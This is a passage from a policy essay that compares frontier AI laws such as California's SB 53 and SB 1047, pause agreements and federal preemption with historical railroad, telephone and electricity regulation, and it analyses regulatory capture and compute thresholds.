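A 2026 study catalogued 249 instances of capture mechanisms. Such a count can show which tactics are common and make vague suspicions specific. But the total depends on what the researchers count as one instance and which events leave a public trace. The count also weights failed and successful attempts equally. The trade group's letter against the Connecticut bill and Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 would each be one entry, although the governor ignored the letter and legislators adopted many of the amendments.

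A list of tactics also cannot show that the public lost. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for SB 53, a researcher would have to establish what California would have enacted if the developers had stayed silent. SB 1047 is the closest available comparison, but it is a poor one, because the reason Newsom gave for vetoing it was not the developers' main argument.

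## How far the history applies to frontier AI

The railroad, telephone and electricity laws can help predict the effects of an AI law only where the old and new clauses work the same way. The clauses match most closely in how regulators get information and least closely in the rules on market entry.

### Four pairs of clauses

| Founding regulation | Frontier AI counterpart | How well they match |
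|---|---|---|
| Entry certificates and exclusive territories | Thresholds that exempt small developers | Poorly, because the thresholds lighten a newcomer's duties |
| Legal pooling under the 1920 act | Agreements to slow development | Closely in form, but the stated purpose differs |
| State commissions displacing cities | Federal law displacing the states | Closely, if the federal law brings real powers |
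| Commissions that relied on company accounts | Developers that test their own models | Closely |

Certificates of convenience and necessity put the burden on newcomers, while California's SB 53 puts more of it on large developers. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, a developer whose model passes 10^26 operations but whose revenue is $500 million or less must publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report serious incidents. It does not have to write a safety framework or summarize its risk assessments, and the law's civil penalties apply only to larger companies.

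The bill's history also counts against the idea that large developers used it to burden smaller rivals. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the changes lawmakers made to satisfy opponents, who were mostly business and technology groups. Lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which spared the mid-sized companies most likely to challenge the leaders. They also dropped independent audits planned for 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold. These changes support the concern that industry influence will weaken the rules more than the concern that it will keep rivals out.

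A government power to block releases would be closer to a certificate, though the regulator would judge whether a model is dangerous, not whether the market needs another seller. The review could still protect incumbents if they had a formal right to oppose a newcomer's model, as three railroads opposed the Lisbon Railroad's new line in 1928.

A joint slowdown has the same weakness as a railroad pool, because each member gains by cheating while the others comply. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among AI developers that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage.

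Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that such an agreement could be illegal, because courts normally condemn agreements between competitors to restrict output without weighing the benefits. Even a court that did weigh them might not count safety, because the Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would endanger the public. The features that would make a pause reliable, such as binding commitments and inspections, would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed.

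The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks, would protect some of these agreements. Companies could jointly delay or limit AI development if their only purpose was to reduce certain security risks. Under the 1920 act, railroads needed the commission's approval to pool traffic, whereas the AI bill would require only written notice to the Justice Department, which would have to keep the notice confidential. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove their purpose. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk.

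The bill's exemption for sharing information expressly does not cover price-fixing or dividing markets, but the bill does not repeat that limit for agreements to delay. The exclusive-purpose test should exclude a delay meant to raise prices, but outsiders would struggle to detect one because they could not read the notice.

Felstead points out that a law requiring a pause would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Such a law would also let legislators, instead of the leading companies, decide when the pause ends and whether newcomers may catch up during it.

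SB 53 also limits local regulation, as New York State did in New York City in 1907, though on a smaller scale. It displaces any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically governs how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. California cities probably lost little, since AI developers do not need to use their streets as electric companies did. Federal preemption would take more from the states that already have frontier AI laws.

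Utility executives preferred state commissions partly because they feared city councils, but the commissions still received real powers over rates and accounts. The ban on state AI enforcement that the Senate rejected in 2025 offered no comparable powers in return. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a later Senate draft that did, overriding state AI laws but imposing a duty of care on developers and letting the federal government block unsafe models. Congress filled the gap in railroad regulation within months of the *Wabash* decision in 1886, and supporters of preemption could argue that it will fill any gap in AI regulation too. But both chambers had already passed railroad bills by large majorities before that decision.

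The old commissions' dependence on company records is the most useful parallel. SB 53 sets no standard for testing and lets large developers choose their own risk thresholds. They run their own tests and publish summaries, from which they may remove trade secrets. They also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

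Uniform accounts let Wisconsin's commission compare utilities, but AI regulators cannot yet reliably compare even how many operations developers use in training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two published guides to counting them, one of them by an industry group. SB 53 settles part of what to count by including later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

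Safety tests are also harder to check than financial accounts. An auditor can compare a utility's coal bill with the coal it bought, but a model may pass a safety test because the tester did not try very hard to draw out dangerous behavior. A company could therefore report its results honestly and still miss the danger.

### What a fixed compute line catches

Falling costs can make a compute threshold outdated, as they did the maximum rates in the railroad charters of the 1850s.

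Keith Lindsey's study of early technology laws, *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), cites a projection that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million by 2029. The projection comes from *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report by the think tank CNAS, which estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate the price falls roughly 28 percent a year, to about $112 million in 2025, $81 million in 2026 and $59 million in 2027.

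A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more developers each year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its scenarios for 2027 ranged from about 10 to 80 models.

SB 1047 covered only models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million. In 2024, $100 million bought about 0.65 × 10^26 operations, so the compute threshold decided which models the bill covered. By 2029 the same money would buy 3.2 × 10^26 operations, and models trained with less than that would not be covered. Lindsey notes that the bill let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027 but gave it no power to lower the cost threshold.

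Better training methods create the opposite problem. CNAS estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every 8.4 months, a drop of about 140-fold over five years. At that rate, a developer in 2029 could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations using about 7 × 10^23, for about $220,000.

The table applies these figures to four invented developers in 2029.

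| Developer | Operations | Training cost | Yearly revenue | 10^26 line alone | SB 1047's tests | SB 53's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | 10^28 | $3.1 billion | $20 billion | Covered | Covered | Full duties |
| Startup | 2 × 10^26 | $62 million | $40 million | Covered | Exempt | Light duties |
| Supermarket chain | 2 × 10^26 | $62 million | $5 billion | Covered | Exempt | Full duties |
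| Efficient small lab | 7 × 10^23 | $220,000 | $5 million | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

Adding a revenue test spares the startup most of the paperwork while keeping the leader covered. But SB 53 counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, so the supermarket chain's grocery sales subject it to full duties. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal counts only revenue from AI, and would exempt the chain unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

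No revenue test covers small, efficient labs. Whether this matters depends on which models are dangerous. If the main risk comes from the most capable models of the day, the law covers the right companies. But if a model with 2024 abilities can help someone build a weapon, it can still do so in 2029, although defenses may have improved. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might later need another law. Lindsey reports that Nathan Calvin, an adviser on SB 1047, thought no form of regulation could cover small, specialized models.

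These figures extend trends measured by early 2024, and prices may have fallen faster. Lindsey cites a secondhand report that Anthropic trained a model released in early 2025 with just under 10^26 operations for a few tens of millions of dollars.

### Where the comparison fails

The old laws mostly governed prices and service, and were meant to protect customers. A farmer knew what a railroad charged and could complain. SB 53 addresses incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The victims may never have used the model, and its customers may have no complaints before the incident happens.

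This difference limits what we can learn from the historical studies. Freight rates and share prices can show whether a railroad law helped shippers, but they could not show that an AI law had prevented a disaster. In Peltzman's model, the regulator seeks support from both firms and customers, and both might want a dangerous product released quickly. A captured AI regulator could therefore allow lax testing without any rise in prices.

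Older safety laws are closer to AI rules in purpose. Lindsey describes Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which held steam-powered road vehicles to very low speeds and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Railways and operators of horse-drawn carriages lobbied for restrictions. Lawmakers had heavy traction engines in mind, but the rules also applied to the much lighter cars of the 1890s. Parliament repealed the flag requirement in 1896. Critics have blamed the law for Britain's loss of its early lead in cars, a claim Lindsey does not try to prove. The episode shows that a rule can address a real danger and also suit industries threatened by the new technology.

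AI companies also have no equivalent of local track or wires. A developer can serve customers anywhere from a distant data center, so an exclusive territory would make little sense. Training a leading model does have a high fixed cost, as building a railroad did, and CNAS expected this to leave only a few companies at the frontier, though it also expected older abilities to spread quickly as costs fell.

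Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add competition that Bell and Insull did not face. Some of the best come from China. If American developers used a law to raise prices, customers could switch to these models. Their availability also weakens safety rules, because an American law cannot easily control what a foreign developer trains at home.

### What policy writers take from the history

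*AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) defends applying the tools of utility regulation to AI. Sitaraman, a law professor, describes utilities as services that other businesses depend on, usually in markets where high costs, network effects or the difficulty of switching suppliers make competition work poorly. AI has some of these features. A duty to treat customers equally, like the one the 1887 act imposed on railroads, could stop a developer from favoring its own applications over those of companies that build on its model. Sitaraman also rejects the idea that a rule must be the result of regulatory capture if some businesses benefit from it, since many utility rules protected one business from another.

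Sitaraman quotes Altman's prediction that intelligence will be a utility like electricity or water. The history gives a reason for caution here, because Vail and Insull also described their companies as public services, and asked for protection from rivals in return for regulation. Lawmakers could require equal treatment of customers without limiting entry, but they would have to resist requests for that protection. An equal-treatment rule would also do little about catastrophic risk, and it would need to let developers refuse dangerous customers.

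In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues against government ownership or central control of AI. He says that societies discover which ideas work through competition, and that an ownership stake would push officials into choosing which companies and designs deserve support. Telephone history supports this argument, since officials encouraged mergers when the government ran the system in 1918 and 1919. But the argument applies much less to independent safety testing, which leaves companies free to choose their products. Thierer accepts generally applicable regulation as an alternative to ownership.

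Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) argues that government decisions helped keep the internet open, including a 1956 settlement that opened AT&T's patents and rules that gave computer networks equal access to telephone lines. Free-market writers often cite the early internet as proof that light regulation works, and the Brookings argument is a fair objection to the claim that its openness came from having no rules. It does not prove that similar rules would suit AI.

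Two writers object to letting the companies lead. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's proposals all favor Anthropic, because they would require rivals to adopt practices it already has. Karpf also doubts that evaluators embedded in a company can stay independent, reasoning that if entry-level staff earn about $400,000 and an evaluator with the same skills earns a fifth of that, the evaluator will eventually apply for a job at the company.

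Reformers had similar reasons for suspicion when utilities paid for most of the National Civic Federation's inquiry. But companies did not decide everything in Wisconsin's law, which let cities buy out private companies. Amodei has also moved towards Karpf's position by asking Congress to make the safeguards mandatory. The random assignment and common fund in Anthropic's June framework would make evaluators less dependent on any one company but would not close the pay gap.

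In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call on Congress to create an expert agency for technology. They criticize the government's informal methods, such as the June 2026 export order against Anthropic, which officials lifted within weeks, after private negotiations. George Perkins made a similar complaint about the Kingsbury letter.

Hassabis has proposed an industry body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart answer that the Authority works only because it enforces federal law and a government agency supervises it. The courts weakened the early Interstate Commerce Commission, which supports Ramzanali and Lenhart's emphasis on legal power. The best argument against them is that the Commission later relied on the railroads for political support, which suggests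 that even an agency with strong powers needs allies outside the industry to stay independent.

Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) draws its lesson from the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which tried to bring competition to telephone and cable markets by focusing on chokepoints, such as the wires into customers' homes. Brookings proposes, first, equal access to AI chokepoints, including computing power and models, and second, safety oversight.

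Brookings's own account weakens the case for this order, because it concludes that "scale won" and that the communications industry became concentrated again. Brookings takes this as proof that competition policy needs constant attention. The claim that oversight is impossible without open access is also too strong, since a law can give an evaluator access to a model without giving competitors any. Brookings does identify a risk that safety laws miss, that developers could use control of their models to dominate the applications built on them.

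### Lessons for drafting AI laws

The history gives good support for keeping established firms out of decisions about entry. Laws that required new firms to get a certificate let commissions refuse newcomers that customers wanted, as Ohio's commission did in New Washington in 1912, and the 1935 trucking law favored firms that were already operating. An AI law can require safety evidence without having regulators decide whether the market needs another developer or letting rivals argue that it does not. The history provides much less evidence about whether audits and reports would deter newcomers.

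**The case for giving regulators their own information is well supported.** Railroads saved their best evidence for court, and electric holding companies kept their books beyond the reach of state commissions. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* describes a modern case in which many businesses joined a federal program for sharing news of cyber threats but few contributed anything useful. The best remedy is less certain. CSIS points to aviation, where companies send incident reports to an independent research center that circulates them anonymously. That protects companies that report honestly, but a regulator also needs direct access to models to find what companies leave out.

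**One weakly supported recommendation is to publish who asked for each clause of a bill.** A Pennsylvania Railroad lawyer wrote the Elkins Act, which also helped small merchants, so authorship alone does not reliably show who gains. The committee's list of changes to SB 53 is more useful because it links specific concessions to the bill's opponents. No study of the founding laws tested whether such disclosure improved them.

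**The evidence for paying for expert staff is weak.** Joseph Eastman's complaint that the Massachusetts board lacked experts fits Karpf's warning about pay, but he was only one reformer. None of the state comparisons measured whether better-staffed commissions produced better results. Lindsey suggests copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors work at power plants but report to officials outside them.

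**Setting dates for reviewing thresholds (mere analogy).** The history clearly shows that fixed numbers become outdated, but American lawmakers responded by creating permanent commissions, so it offers little evidence about scheduled reviews. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Lawmakers removed a clause that would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, so an outdated threshold will remain until the legislature changes it.
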